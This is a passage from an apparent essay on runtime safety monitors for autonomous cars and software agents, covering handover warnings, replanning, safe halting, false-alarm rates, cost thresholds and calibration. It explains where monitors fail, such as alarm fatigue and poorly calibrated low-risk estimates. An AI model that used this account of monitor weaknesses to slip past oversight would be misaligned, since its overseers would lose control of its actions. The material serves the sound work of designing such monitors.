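A person needs a long warning to take control. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken three seconds to take over after an audible alert that the system was disengaging. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 45 metres in three seconds, so it would need almost 64 metres to stop, compared with 19 if a program braked immediately. One response from one operator doesn't establish an average, but a 0.34-second warning is clearly too short for any driver to use.

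Handing control to a person suits events that the machine can predict well in advance. Uber's car alerted its operator well before it left the area covered by its map. If she had not taken over by the time the system disengaged, the car alerted her again and began to slow down. The early alert gave her time to respond, and slowing down was a safe fallback if she did not.

Replanning lets the machine finish its task, but the new plan has to arrive before the backup is needed. A language model like the one in SANDRA can take several seconds to answer, and a car can wait that long only if it has a checked way to stop while it waits. A software agent can delay most commands for several seconds without harm. The monitor can use that time to request a different plan or a person's approval, as long as it does so before the agent runs a command that nobody can undo.

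Halting is simple and fast, but it is safe only if the machine can stay where it stops. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues give it a circular holding path as a backup. For a spacecraft near another, they describe orbits that keep a safe distance without using fuel. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane may be hit from behind.

Software can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is replacing a server's firewall rules, and a monitor halts it after it has removed the old rules but before it installs the new ones. The server is now open to attack, although each completed step was part of a safe plan. A better backup would restore the old rules before stopping. Engineers have to prepare such a backup before the agent begins, because the monitor's alarm may come at any step.

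### Nine correct alarms and a thousand false ones

How disruptive a response can be depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose a software agent carries out 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags nine of the harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Its precision is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

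A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need almost 17 hours to find the nine harmful actions and would have to stay alert through more than 100 false alarms for each correct one.

In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%, with the same recall and false alarm rate as before. Of 100 actions, it would flag 45 harmful ones and, on average, half a harmless one. A developer who reports precision from a balanced test is therefore reporting it for conditions that will almost never occur in use.

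Raising recall to 100% would add only one correct alarm. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.009%, or nine in 100,000. A second check can help. If it had the same recall and false alarm rate and made its errors independently, both checks would flag about eight harmful actions and ten harmless ones, and precision would rise to about 45%. Two checks that use similar models tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the improvement would be smaller. A second check also takes time. A command waiting in memory can be held while the check runs, but the car in Tempe had only 1.2 seconds left and used one of them on a second check.

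### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A precision of 0.9% may still be acceptable if a miss is much more expensive than a false alarm. Let $p$ be the estimated chance that an action is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of letting a harmful action through, and $C_f$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the action run has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$, and stopping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$. Stopping is cheaper when

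$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

Suppose a false alarm wastes two minutes and a harmful action takes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to repair. The threshold is then 2/1,202, or about 0.17%. It is this low because repairing a harmful action takes 600 times as long as dealing with a false alarm. Without a monitor, the ten harmful actions would take 12,000 minutes to repair. With the monitor from the example, the one missed action takes 1,200 minutes to repair and the false alarms waste about 2,000, for a total of about 3,200.

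If each false alarm took 15 minutes instead of two, the false alarms alone would take 15,000 minutes, and the company would be better off without the monitor. With nine correct alarms for every 1,000 false ones, the monitor breaks even when a miss wastes about 111 times as much time as a false alarm.

The formula assumes that stopping a harmful action always works and costs nothing. A warning that the agent may ignore is less effective. If the response costs $C_r$ every time and prevents only a share $e$ of the harm, it is worthwhile when

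$$p > \frac{C_r}{e\,C_m}.$$

A warning that takes two minutes and works half the time would need a threshold of about 0.33%, twice as high as before. If the warning took only a few seconds, the threshold would be much lower. A monitor can therefore use several thresholds, with a quick response at low risk and a slower one at high risk. For example, it could prompt the agent to reconsider at 0.1% and call a person at 1%.

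These thresholds make sense only if the estimates are accurate at such low values. A monitor that reports 0.1% when the true risk is 1% will let through actions that it should stop, and engineers need thousands of recorded cases to detect an error of that size. ProbGuard learns each chain from 30 runs, which is enough to guarantee an estimate only to within 25 percentage points. That is far too coarse for a threshold of 0.17%.

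When a life is at stake, the formula gives a threshold close to zero, and a monitor that applied it literally would interrupt almost everything. People would then switch it off or learn to ignore it. Auto GCAS avoids this by waiting. A monitor can usually check again shortly instead of intervening now. If the backup will still work at the next check, waiting adds little risk and may show that the alarm was false. The threshold should therefore be high while there is time to spare and fall as the last safe moment approaches.

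If halting is dangerous, the monitor has to compare the risks of the available responses. Suppose a car on a motorway loses one of its sensors. The chance of a serious crash is 2% if it drives on to its destination, 3% if it stops in its lane, and 0.5% if it slows down and pulls onto the hard shoulder. A rule that stops the car in its lane whenever the risk of driving on exceeds 1% would raise the chance of a crash from 2% to 3%. The car should pull over, and if there is no hard shoulder, it should keep driving until it reaches a safer place to stop.
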